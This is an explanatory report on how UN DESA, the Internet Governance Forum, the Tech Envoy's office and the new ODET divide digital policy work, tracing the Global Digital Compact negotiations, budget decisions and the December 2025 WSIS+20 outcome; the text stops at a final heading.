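# UN DESA, the Global Digital Compact and the UN's digital institutions

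## DESA and the other UN bodies that handle digital policy

The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA) is part of the UN Secretariat in New York and works mostly on development, including poverty, inequality, public institutions and the Sustainable Development Goals. It also hosts the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum (the IGF, or the Forum), an annual UN meeting, supported by year-round work, where participants discuss internet policy but don't negotiate it. The UN calls this format "multistakeholder", meaning that companies, civil society, academics and the technical community take part alongside governments. In a video message to the 2025 meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres called the Forum the primary multistakeholder platform for internet questions, according to IISD's *IGF 2025 Contributes to Global Digital Compact Implementation, WSIS+20*.

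In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, the UN's main agreement on digital cooperation and the governance of AI. It is non-binding and covers connectivity, the digital economy, safety and rights online, data and AI. DESA hosts the UN's main internet forum, the IGF, which discusses nearly all of these topics, but it does not lead the follow-up to the compact. That job went to another part of the same Secretariat, the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy's office), which became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) on 1 January 2025. The reasons are the kind of body DESA is and a series of decisions that Guterres made between 2018 and 2021, partly on the advice of a panel he had appointed.

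### What kind of body DESA is

UN DESA is a Secretariat department, staffed by international civil servants who work for the Secretary-General and for bodies made up of member states. It says part of its job is to support deliberations in the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, the UN's main body for development questions) and various commissions. Its head, Li Junhua, is an Under-Secretary-General. The UN says his post involves managing the department, advising the Secretary-General on sustainable development and overseeing the Development Account, a part of the regular budget that pays for programmes in ten Secretariat entities.

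DESA's budget is part of the UN's and appears as section 9 of the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2027* (2026). The General Assembly's Fifth Committee, on which every member state sits, debates that section along with all the others. Its round on the 2026 budget ran from 6 October to 30 December 2025 and ended in deep cuts, as IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reported. States pay for the regular budget through compulsory dues, called "assessed contributions". Voluntary funding, which the UN calls "extrabudgetary", is additional.

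The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which deals with digital technologies, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, are specialized agencies, each with its own founding treaty, member states, governing bodies and budget. The UN Secretary-General cannot give either of them orders. Unlike DESA, ITU has its own council to report to. ITU's *Internet Governance Forum 2025* (2025) shows that its Secretary-General sent a note on the results of the 2025 IGF to a working group of that council.

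In January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from a long list of international bodies, including DESA and UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) but not ITU. A state cannot resign from a UN department such as DESA, and the order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. Guterres replied that assessed contributions are a legal obligation under the UN Charter for every member, as IISD's *US Withdraws from 65 International Organizations, UN Agencies* reported. The US can stay away from DESA's meetings and withhold money, but it still sits in the General Assembly, which gives DESA its instructions. By contrast, a country can leave UNESCO while remaining in the UN, and Deen (2026),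 in *Will the Future of the UN be Dictated by a Hostile US?*, lists UNESCO among the agencies from which the US has withdrawn.

A Secretary-General has much more control over DESA's work on digital policy than over ITU's or UNESCO's. He can appoint a new adviser to work alongside DESA and give that person part of the digital portfolio, provided member states will pay for it. He has no comparable power to reassign the work of a specialized agency.

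### Who does what

Much of the division of labour among UN bodies dates from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The summit set eleven fields of work, called "action lines" (C1 to C11), and one or more UN bodies facilitate each. *WSIS Backgrounder* (Teleanu, 2024) lists the lead bodies for each line as of May 2024.

| Body | What it is | Action lines it leads | Other digital work |
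|---|---|---|---|
| DESA | Secretariat department, New York | C1 (role of governments and others), C7 e-government, C11 (international cooperation) | Hosts the IGF secretariat; publishes the E-Government Survey |
| ITU | Specialized agency, Geneva | C2 (infrastructure), C4 (capacity building), C5 (confidence and security) | Secretariat of the UN Group on the Information Society; co-organizes the WSIS Forum |
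| UNESCO | Specialized agency, Paris | C3 (access to information), C8 (culture and language), C9 (media), C10 (ethics), C7 e-learning and e-science | Ethics of AI; co-organizes the WSIS Forum |
| UNCTAD | UN trade and development body, Geneva | C7 e-business | Services the Commission on Science and Technology for Development; co-organizes the WSIS Forum |
| Tech Envoy's office, now ODET | Secretariat office, New York | None | Coordinates digital work across the UN; supports the Compact's follow-up |

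The UN Development Programme (UNDP) leads C6, on the legal and policy environment, and bodies such as the World Health Organization handle the remaining parts of C7. UNESCO's claim to a role in AI ethics is based on both an action line and a text of its own to promote, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021.

Three mechanisms coordinate this work, and DESA leads none of them. The facilitators meet to review their action lines at the WSIS Forum, a yearly event in Geneva that is separate from the IGF and organized by ITU, UNESCO, UNDP and UNCTAD. The UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS) brings the UN bodies together. Its chair rotates every year and ITU provides its secretariat under the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on the twenty-year review of WSIS (WSIS+20), according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. The Commission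 on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), an intergovernmental body, assesses progress and advises ECOSOC. UNCTAD's staff prepare the commission's annual report, and DESA is one of the contributors.

UN DESA's *Report on the Implementation of the Outcomes of the World Summit* (2026) is a useful guide to what the department does, though a self-written account is unlikely to understate its role. The report gives most prominence to the WSIS+20 review, for which DESA was the secretariat in 2025. DESA staff organized the consultations, prepared successive drafts of the outcome document and compiled the negotiating tables for the two ambassadors in charge, Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya. The Tech Envoy's office supported the UN's other big digital process, the Global Digital Compact.

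DESA's best-known digital product is the E-Government Survey, which has appeared roughly every two years since 2001 and covers all 193 member states (Aquaro, *Launch of the United Nations E-Government Survey 2024*, 2024). It scores each country from 0 to 1 on the E-Government Development Index, which combines online services, telecommunication infrastructure and human capital. DESA released the latest edition on 19 November 2026. South Korea ranked first, the world average rose from 0.6382 to 0.6675, and 10 countries remained in the lowest group (Xinhua, *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist*, 2026). The survey is also DESA's most direct work on AI. It looks at governments moving towards AI systems that coordinate workflows and anticipate what people need, and DESA advises that officials must stay responsible for the decisions.

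The Division for Public Institutions and Digital Government, which produces the survey and houses the IGF secretariat, is small. It had 56 posts in 2025 and had filled 37 of them by December. Its budget averaged $12.5 million a year over 2021–2025. These figures come from the *Evaluation of the Department of Economic and Social Affairs Subprogramme 7* (2026) by the Office of Internal Oversight Services, the UN's internal evaluator. Governments and partners rated the division's work highly, but it could not respond within the year to between 31% and 41% of governments' requests for training and advice.

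Ethiopia, one of the evaluation's four case studies, hosted the IGF in 2022. DESA followed up by studying how Ethiopian ministries handle data and holding workshops that brought officials, companies and civil society together on the subject for the first time. The technology ministry then created a data governance desk and drafted a directive on data sharing. At the time of the evaluation, the desk was short of resources, the ministry had no authority over other ministries' data, and the government had not finalized the directive. OIOS found the same pattern across the division's work, which raised awareness much more often than it changed policy. A unit this stretched would have struggled to take on the Compact as well, though the evaluation came after the decisions to place the Compact elsewhere, and there is no sign that capacity was the reason for them.

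### How DESA runs the IGF

The Forum's mandate comes from paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, one of the two texts agreed at the 2005 summit. Governments could not agree on who should run the internet, or fully agree on what "internet governance" meant, so they compromised by asking the Secretary-General to convene a forum for discussion. The paragraph's twelve points ask the Forum, among other things, to discuss public policy on the internet, connect bodies that deal with different parts of it, share good practice and help developing countries take part. The Forum must also identify emerging issues "and, where appropriate, make recommendations", a clause that Teleanu describes as often ignored. It passes no resolutions and makes no treaties. The General Assembly renewed the mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, and made the Forum permanent in December 2025.

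The twelve points don't mention DESA. The summit addressed its request to the Secretary-General, who entrusted DESA's Under-Secretary-General with institutional support for the secretariat, according to the IGF's *About the Internet Governance Forum*.

- The secretariat sits at the UN Office in Geneva, an ocean away from the department it belongs to. The evaluators' organization chart gives it seven staff. In UN terms it is a "project" with voluntary funding, and a project document sets its terms of reference.
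- The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) plans the programme. The Secretary-General appoints its 40 members from governments, companies, civil society and the academic and technical communities, and normally replaces a third of them each year. For 2025 he made an exception and chose all 40 from former members and from the group that had prepared the ground for the Forum before Tunis. The aim was continuity during the WSIS+20 review, according to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026).
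- The Leadership Panel, which dates from 2022, is meant to carry the Forum's ideas to bodies that can make decisions. It has ten members whom the Secretary-General appoints and five who sit by virtue of their office: representatives of the past, current and next host countries, the MAG's chair, and the Tech Envoy.
- The host government pays the organizational and conference costs of the annual meeting, under an agreement that it signs with DESA. Norway did so in 2025, when more than 9,000 people took part in over 260 sessions. Kenya is next, with a meeting in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *21st Internet Governance Forum Fixed for December 14 to 18 in Kenya*.

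The Tech Envoy, who heads the office that leads on the Compact, has a formal seat on the Leadership Panel of the Forum that DESA hosts, so the two operations were never fully separate.

DESA's strongest influence over the Forum is probably financial. The secretariat depends on a trust fund that DESA administers. Governments, companies, technical organizations and civil society contribute to the fund, and a separate association collects small donations and passes some of them on. The fund pays for staff, fellowships, some of the work between meetings, and travel for MAG members from developing countries.

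The certified accounts for 2025, in the United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026), show how this works out. Donors gave $2,424,841 and investments earned $95,341, for a total income of $2,520,182. On the other side, staff cost $1,170,062 and travel $377,097. Grants, general operating costs and a few small items, including a minor credit on contracts, bring direct spending to $1,684,916. The UN then adds a charge for its own administrative support, $219,023, which is 13% of direct spending:

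$219,023 ÷ $1,684,916 = 0.13

Total spending was therefore $1,903,939, about 61% of it on staff. The 13% charge applies to what the secretariat spends, not to donations, so unspent money in the fund is not charged.

The fund ended the year with a surplus of $616,243. Including the balance from earlier years and an exchange-rate gain, but excluding unpaid pledges, it had $3,247,850 available, enough for about twenty months at the 2025 rate of spending. That is a decent reserve for a small project but a modest sum for the year-round work of a forum this size, and no donor has to give again next year. The accounts do not include the host's costs for the meeting itself. The rest of the division has steadier funding, with about $7.6 million of its roughly $13.8 million for 2025 coming from the regular budget. ODET participates in a different voluntary fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund. That fund's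 *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) lists five participating UN organizations, which do not include DESA.

### How digital cooperation moved to the Secretary-General's own office

In July 2018 Guterres appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to consider how governments, companies and others could work together on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology. Its June 2019 report offered three designs. One would have spread governance across many loosely connected networks, and another would have built on the idea of a digital commons. The third, "IGF Plus", would have kept the existing Forum and added an "accelerator" to advance cooperation on particular issues, a policy incubator, an observatory and a help desk. This option appeared to suit DESA best, since the new parts would have been attached to a forum DESA already hosted.

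In the same report, the panel also suggested a technology envoy who could spot new problems early, coordinate the digital work of UN entities and advise the Secretary-General, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. DESA was one of those entities.

Guterres took up both ideas in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of June 2020. He saw "momentum in support of the IGF Plus model" and backed several reforms: a more focused agenda, tracks for ministers or parliamentarians, better fundraising, stronger links with the national and regional forums, and the high-level body that became the Leadership Panel. These reforms would improve the existing Forum without giving it any power to make decisions. He also announced that he would appoint the envoy to advise the UN's senior leadership and serve as a "first port of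 call" for governments, industry and civil society. The new office was to lead the Roadmap's implementation while fully respecting other UN bodies' mandates. From then on, an office outside DESA coordinated the Roadmap's list of actions, including the reform of the IGF.

Our Common Agenda, Secretary-General Guterres's 2021 report on the future of the UN, urged the IGF in paragraph 93 to "adapt, innovate and reform". It also proposed a Global Digital Compact that would set out shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future. The IGF had a mandate to discuss policy but not to negotiate a compact among states, so the preparatory work went to the Tech Envoy's office. In June 2022 Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, to run the office. Gill had been executive director of the High-level Panel whose report first described the envoy's job.

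## How the Compact was negotiated and how it produced a new UN office

Gill's office began by collecting written contributions through an online consultation between June 2022 and April 2023. It later posted the negotiators' letters and background papers on its United Nations website, *An Open, Safe & Secure Digital Future for All*. In October 2022 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators, the two diplomats who run a negotiation and draft its text. They spent most of their year together planning the process and listening. Guterres published his ideas for the Compact in a policy brief in May 2023, and Zambia replaced Rwanda as co-facilitator that October.

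General Assembly decision 77/568 was the formal basis for the talks and promised open consultations among governments, according to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. If governments agreed on a text, they would annex it to the Pact for the Future, the main product of a summit planned for September 2024. The Pact also dealt with peace and security, development finance and reform of the UN itself, so a dispute over any of these could have blocked the Compact too.

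### From an outline to a third revision

Chola Milambo of Zambia and Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden sent states a roadmap in December 2023 and an outline of "structural elements" on 23 February 2024. After two days of consultations and a round of written comments, they issued the first full draft, called the "zero draft", on 1 April. In their covering letter, Milambo and Eneström (2024) also announced periodic meetings to update companies, civil society and other stakeholders. The first was a ninety-minute video call. These stakeholders could comment throughout the process, but only states negotiated the text.

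The first reading took place on 2 and 3 May. A revised text, Rev.1, followed on 15 May, and Eneström and Milambo (2024) scheduled four more days of meetings on it in June. Rev.2 came out on 26 June and Rev.3 on 11 July.

The plans for follow-up shrank during the negotiations. The zero draft, which appears in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, included a high-level review by states every two years, each ending in a negotiated declaration, and an annual report by the Secretary-General. By Rev.3, only one review remained, in the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027, along with one preparatory report.

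A proposed advisory service on digital human rights was also weakened during the negotiations. The zero draft asked the Secretary-General for a plan to set it up. Rev.1, in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), left the service to voluntary funding, and in Rev.2, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), states merely took note of it "within existing resources". Governments were evidently reluctant to pay for new institutions, which matters for the office discussed below.

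### The broken silence

The co-facilitators put Rev.3 under a silence procedure, under which the text would count as agreed unless a state objected before 3 p.m. in New York on 16 July. Delegations had 72 hours to respond, and the General Assembly first used this method during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3*.

More than ten objections arrived. The EU, the US, Russia and the G77 (the main bloc of developing countries) were among the objectors, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) from DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain. If the EU and the G77 objected as blocs, most UN members supported at least one objection.

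DENIC reported that Western governments disliked the chapters on data governance, AI and follow-up, which they thought created too many new institutions and processes and gave too little support to the IGF. States also clashed over cross-border data flows and military uses of technology, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. Veni Markovski of ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names, wrote on a mailing list that the disputed passages included one against internet shutdowns and several on the IGF. Public sources give less detail about which state objected to which sentence.

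Only the disputed passages were open for further negotiation. States discussed them on 19 August, according to a later message from Markovski. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), civil society groups complained that the co-facilitators had published every earlier draft but not Rev.3. The groups had to campaign on a text they could see only through leaks. An unofficial copy of Rev.4 became public on 28 August. The DNS Research Federation found that the wording on internet governance had changed from "must remain" global to "continues" to be global, and that the language on building on WSIS had been weakened most.

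### The Russian amendment

The President of the General Assembly submitted the final package on 20 September, two days before the summit opened. At the opening, Russia tabled an amendment, A/79/L.3, to the Pact as a whole. It would have added a paragraph barring the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". Both the principle and the quoted phrase come from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. Russia complained that the negotiators had ignored its concerns and that the process lacked transparency. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria co-sponsored the amendment, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) also lists Venezuela.

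The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, responded with a no-action motion. If such a motion passes, the Assembly drops the proposal without voting on its content. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted against. China, Algeria, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus as resolution 79/1.

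The lopsided vote was on whether to consider Russia's amendment, so it doesn't measure support for the Compact, on which states never voted. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, distanced Russia from the consensus on both texts, but he singled out disarmament and the role of non-governmental organizations in the UN human rights office, as TASS reported. He later said that provisions lacking consensus placed no obligations on Russia, according to Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024). This had little legal effect because the Compact is non-binding. China, by contrast, welcomed the Compact after the vote, with the UN as the "main channel" for digital governance.

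### Who supported the negotiators

The Tech Envoy's office supported the co-facilitators. It ran the website, published the consultation inputs and helped with the May 2023 policy brief, which mapped the UN's existing digital forums and identified overlaps and gaps. Other parts of the Secretariat informally advised the co-facilitators on which paragraphs would cost money. The drafts went out under the ambassadors' names, and no public record shows who first wrote any given clause. Still, the office had an obvious interest in the outcome because one clause would decide its future.

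There is no public record of DESA drafting text for the co-facilitators or acting as their secretariat, as it did for the WSIS+20 review a year later. DESA staff may have commented on drafts internally. The department's one documented contribution came before the talks, in November 2021, when it worked with the Tech Envoy's office on a survey of digital work across the UN. More than 40 UN entities submitted over 500 entries. The survey was for Guterres's 2020 Roadmap, and the Tech Envoy's office used it to find gaps and avoid duplicating other bodies' work.

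The adopted Compact does not mention DESA either. It names ITU, UNCTAD, UNDP and UNESCO as contributors to digital cooperation and looks to them to support implementation, particularly on closing digital divides. It also mentions Giga, ITU's project with UNICEF to connect schools to the internet, and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The same four entities appear in every draft from April onwards. From Rev.2 the list came with the words "including but not limited to", so DESA falls under the general reference to UN entities. In Rev.3 the co-facilitators also recognized that ECOSOC would help to review progress, which gave DESA an indirect role because it supports ECOSOC's meetings.

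### Paragraph 72

The clause on a coordinating office went through more changes than its final, rather bland wording suggests.

| Version | Paragraph | What states would do | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April 2024 | 61 | Recommend that the General Assembly create a "dedicated office" in the Secretariat | Includes a liaison presence in Geneva; no mention of the Tech Envoy's office |
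| Rev.1, 15 May | 70 | Ask the Secretary-General to propose an office within the Secretariat | The office absorbs the Tech Envoy's office; Geneva disappears |
| Rev.2, 26 June | 72 | Commit to establishing an office, and ask for a proposal | The office is "lean", a focal point for states and stakeholders, and in charge of coherent follow-up; "within the Secretariat" disappears |
| Rev.3, 11 July | 72 | Ask for a proposal, after consultations with member states | The commitment, "lean", the focal point and the follow-up role disappear; "mandate renewal" is new |
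| Adopted text, 22 September | 72 | Same as Rev.3 | Punctuation only |

The clause in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) matches the adopted wording in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*, except for a comma and the way the session number is written. Breaking the silence procedure reopened much of the Compact but not this clause, on which states had made their concessions by 11 July.

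The drafts do not record who asked for each change, but the objections are fairly clear. One was cost, which the word "lean" seems meant to address. Another was duplication, since the UN already had several bodies for coordinating digital work. From Rev.2 on, the office had to work "closely with existing mechanisms". Rev.3 also dropped a sentence, present in all three earlier drafts, that recognized the Secretary-General's role in leading digital collaboration across the UN.

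The third worry was that power would move to New York. Much of the UN's digital work takes place in Geneva, and the Compact shifted part of the discussion to headquarters. Our Future Agenda's *Download on the Global Digital Compact* said that New York would give digital questions more visibility, but that talks there tend to be more political, which makes agreement harder. The case for a central office was strongest for small delegations, which can't follow a dozen agencies and would benefit from a single point of contact.

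Paragraph 72 as adopted gives the office one explicit job, to "facilitate system-wide coordination". It doesn't put the office in charge of following up the Compact. Rev.2 had included that role, but it was removed within two weeks and later returned in the Secretary-General's budget proposal. Elsewhere the Compact addresses its requests to the Secretary-General, such as one for a map of who is implementing what. In principle he could have given those tasks to DESA, as he had with the IGF, but he gave them to the new office, and states accepted this when they approved its budget.

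### What Guterres asked for and what he got

Guterres's proposal reached the General Assembly on 8 November 2024 in the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). He requested $8,474,000 for 2025 to carry out the Pact and its annexes, including $3,290,400 for the Compact. Most of the Compact's share was for the new office, ODET.

ODET would have sixteen posts on the regular budget. Six already existed in the Tech Envoy's office, funded by voluntary contributions, and ten would be new. The request budgeted the new posts at half their yearly cost in 2025 because hiring takes time, so the total cost would have risen from $2,691,700 that year to $3,436,900 in 2026.

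The Tech Envoy's office was small and relied on donations. At the end of November 2024 it had eleven positions, two vacant and three held by junior professionals. Between January 2021 and November 2024 it had raised $5,271,782, about 62% of it from the EU ($1,794,475) and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy ($1.5 million). Moving the six core posts to the regular budget would make the office much less dependent on these two donors.

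Before the Fifth Committee decides on spending, it hears from the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), an expert body that vets the Secretariat's requests. ACABQ's report, also called *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), shows that its members pressed the Secretariat on what the office would add. They asked what "emerging technologies" meant and learned that the UN has no single definition. They also received a list of existing coordination groups:

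- The Chief Executives Board and its High-level Committee on Programmes bring together the leadership of the whole UN system.
- The UN Group on the Information Society has 39 member agencies.
- A task team on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals has 47 members, and DESA and UNCTAD provide its secretariat.
- ITU and UNESCO run a working group on AI.

ACABQ noted that the UN had the IGF as well.

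The Secretariat replied that none of these had a mandate broad enough to coordinate the Compact's implementation or represent the UN on it to outsiders. This is partly circular, because the Compact was three months old and no existing body could have had a mandate for it. The better argument was that each of the other groups covers either one part of the field, such as WSIS or AI, or everything the UN does. The Secretariat also promised that ODET would practise "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight", so that DESA, ITU and the others would keep their own work.

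ACABQ was only partly convinced. It wanted a full map of existing mechanisms first, and recommended a phased start. The General Assembly would convert the six existing posts but reject all ten new ones "at this stage". ACABQ also recommended cutting the office's travel and consultancy budgets by 10%.

In the Fifth Committee, the UK said it was disappointed by the size of the cuts, and the US backed the Pact but regretted how late the papers had arrived, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*. The session was about to close, so there was little time to argue. On 24 December 2024 the committee followed ACABQ's advice. The General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/258 without a vote the same day, according to the United Nations' *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024).

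| Money for 2025 | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| ODET | $2,691,700 | $1,543,000 |
| UNCTAD, for a working group on data governance | $396,700 | $176,900 |
| Office space, documents and administrative support | $202,000 | $0 |
| **Total for the Compact** | **$3,290,400** | **$1,719,900** |
| DESA, for the Compact | $0 | $0 |
| DESA, for the rest of the Pact | $858,300 | $677,100 |

The approved amounts come from Part X of the text that the Fifth Committee sent to the United Nations General Assembly. ODET received 57% of what Guterres had asked for. DESA's money was for parts of the Pact other than the Compact, mainly an expert group on measures of development that go beyond GDP. The United Nations press release *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025* reports $2.9 million and seven new posts for the Pact, but that sum excludes the Compact's $1.7 million, and all seven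 posts went to political affairs.

The refusals also concentrated the office more heavily in New York. Guterres had planned four posts in Geneva, close to ITU and UNCTAD, but three were among the ten that ACABQ opposed, leaving one.

### ODET's first year

The launch statement of 1 January 2025, the United Nations' *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), lists five tasks for ODET:

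- act as an advocate and focal point for digital cooperation;
- facilitate policy dialogue among governments and other stakeholders;
- advise senior UN leaders on technology trends;
- strengthen coordination across the UN system;
- support the follow-up and implementation of the Compact.

The first three functions came from the Tech Envoy's office. The Secretariat had told ACABQ that negotiators understood "incorporating the activities" of that office to mean keeping its functions, so the focal-point role survived even though states had cut it from Rev.2. The coordination function comes directly from paragraph 72 of the Compact.

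ODET gained more from a permanent place in the UN budget than from the amount it received. Its $1,543,000 was less than the donor-funded IGF secretariat spent in 2025, but all member states pay for ODET's core posts. ODET could still seek donations, though the Secretariat did not assume that the Tech Envoy's donors would keep giving.

ACABQ had left open the possibility of more posts in the next budget, and the original United Nations proposal for 2026 included additional resources for ODET. Guterres then had to revise the whole proposal downwards, cutting the United Nations budget by 15.1%, to $3,238.2 million before adjustments for inflation and exchange rates, and reducing staffing to 11,594 posts. These cuts made it harder for the new office to obtain the ten posts it had just been refused.

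## The Internet Governance Forum and the overlap with the Compact's follow-up

ODET can coordinate UN agencies, but governments, companies and civil society also needed a place to discuss the Compact's progress together. The IGF already offered one, but in his May 2023 policy brief Guterres proposed another, an annual Digital Cooperation Forum that the Secretary-General would convene to follow up the Compact. The IGF would have continued alongside it.

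### The argument over a second forum

Internet technical organizations and civil society groups replied that the new forum would duplicate the IGF. They said two annual meetings with overlapping agendas would compete for the same donors, ministers and travel budgets, and that this would burden small delegations most. They also feared they would have a smaller role in a forum meant to follow up an agreement among states.

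In August 2023 the heads of ICANN and two of the regional bodies that allocate internet addresses, ARIN and APNIC, published a joint statement against a "tripartite" model of digital cooperation among governments, companies and civil society. They objected that the model counted the technical community as part of civil society, although WSIS had treated it as a separate group. The three organizations had their own interest to protect, since the IGF is one of the few UN settings where they sit alongside governments.

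The case for a separate track rested on the IGF's weaknesses, which some of its supporters still conceded three years after the policy brief. Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026), in *Beyond permanence*, want a stronger Forum but consider its main written product, the IGF Messages, inadequate. They describe it as an overnight selection of extracts from what workshop organizers submit. At an April 2026 webinar they summarize, Wout de Natris, who works with one of the Forum's volunteer coalitions, said that few people know about the reports such groups write between meetings, and that the reports rarely influence policy. The keynote speaker, David Souter, asked how much the IGF affects thinking at the World Bank, the World Trade Organization or the boards of big technology companies.

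Ministers have little reason to travel to the Forum because it makes no decisions. Low attendance by governments mattered more for the Compact than for the Forum's usual work, because the Compact consists mostly of promises by states, and checking on those promises means asking governments what they have done.

The argument that the IGF's scope was too narrow was weaker, because the Forum already discusses most of the Compact's topics. Some of the Forum's supporters would like a narrower scope. The IGF (2026) schedule for Nairobi lists 359 sessions in 14 rooms.

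A second multistakeholder forum would not necessarily have done better. It would probably also have had no power to decide anything, and it would have started without the IGF's network of more than 170 national, regional and youth forums. States instead chose a review among governments in the General Assembly, which was a more direct answer to poor attendance.

The adopted Compact does not include a Digital Cooperation Forum. States recognized the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance, promised to keep supporting it, and encouraged voluntary funding to bring in more participants from developing countries. In paragraph 68, they also agreed to build on existing WSIS processes, including the IGF and the WSIS Forum. UNGIS (2025) later cited this passage to support its own case. The IGF could therefore contribute to the follow-up, but states did not put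 it in charge.

### The working group behind the follow-up

In February 2025 an ODET official explained the new arrangements to people planning that year's IGF. According to ODET's *Statement from UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), Guterres and his cabinet had set up a steering committee to guide about 50 UN agencies in carrying out the Pact for the Future. The committee's Working Group on Digital Technologies handles the Compact and the Pact's chapter on science and technology. ODET and ITU co-chair the group. At the time, its vice-chairs included UNESCO, UNDP, UNCTAD and the UN human rights office (OHCHR), and DESA was an ordinary member.

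Most of the Compact's paragraphs address member states, and on these the UN can only offer research, coordination and contacts. Others assign work to the UN system itself, such as a study of how misinformation and disinformation affect the Sustainable Development Goals. For the paragraphs on the IGF, ODET expected the Forum's existing bodies, such as the MAG, to continue their work and report their progress. DESA, which hosts the Forum, and the IGF secretariat would be the "main conduit for information" to a group led by ODET and ITU.

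ODET hoped that national and regional IGFs would help governments decide where to start with the Compact, try out national discussions on priorities, and circulate requests for information.

Much of that information was for the map the Compact had requested, which shows who is implementing what. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 9* says ODET led this work with UNCTAD and marks it as completed. The UN Working Group on Digital Technologies' *GDC Implementation Map* builds on a table from UNGIS, an older inter-agency group, which had matched the Compact's commitments to WSIS action lines in December 2024. ITU provides the secretariat of UNGIS and co-chairs the Working Group, and several other agencies hold senior positions in both. The UN now had two groups coordinating much the same work, although states had avoided a second forum.

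### What states settled in December 2025

The WSIS+20 review, for which DESA was the secretariat, gave states a chance to resolve this overlap. Besides the drafting work, DESA coordinated a briefing on 3 November 2025 at which UN agencies explained their arrangements and their links to the Compact, according to a UN DESA (2025) transcript. Like the Tech Envoy's office a year earlier, DESA was supporting a negotiation that would decide the future of something it ran.

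In a joint submission published by Global Partners Digital (2025) in July 2025, civil society groups asked for a permanent IGF with dedicated funding. They also wanted the Compact's commitments to be implemented through the WSIS framework, and pointed to a Swiss proposal for a joint implementation road map. UNGIS also supported the road map.

In its written comments on the first full draft, ODET called the request to UNGIS redundant and warned that it could undermine the aim of avoiding duplication. The objection was reasonable, since the working group had already produced a map. But without a joint road map, planning for the Compact's follow-up would also have stayed with a group that ODET co-chairs.

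States kept the road map but changed its purpose. Under the draft, UNGIS was to "integrate" the Compact's commitments into the WSIS architecture, but under the final text it is to strengthen coherence between the two, which leaves the Compact as a separate process.

The General Assembly adopted the outcome as resolution 80/173 on 17 December 2025. Ermert called the session remarkably short in *Internet Governance*. One IGF document gives the date as 16 December, the first day of the two-day meeting. The US dissociated itself from the outcome, which recorded its disagreement without blocking the text.

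The paragraphs that matter most for DESA and ODET, in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), are these:

- **Paragraph 99** makes the IGF a permanent UN forum, with a secretariat that DESA continues to host "on a stable and sustainable basis". The Tunis Agenda had left the choice of host to the Secretary-General, so DESA's role now has a firmer footing.
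- **Paragraph 101** asks the Forum to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". The G77 had called for more direct engagement of developing-country governments, and the last few words reassure those who feared a track for governments alone.
- **Paragraph 103** calls for a stronger secretariat. It also invites the Secretary-General, with DESA's support, to propose sustainable funding during the Assembly's eightieth session, which ended in September 2026. It names no sum.
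- **Paragraph 109** merely "notes" the creation of ODET, whereas states "applaud" the IGF's development in paragraph 96. The cool wording hides a gain for ODET. Its task now includes support for the Compact's follow-up, which states had cut from the Compact's own clause on the office.
- **Paragraphs 121 and 122** keep UNGIS as the inter-agency mechanism for policy coherence on digital matters and request the joint road map. ODET's job of system-wide coordination sounds very similar, and states did not draw a line between them.
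- **Paragraph 125** provides that the General Assembly's 2027 review of the Compact will draw on contributions from the IGF, the CSTD and the action line facilitators.

### Paying for a permanent forum

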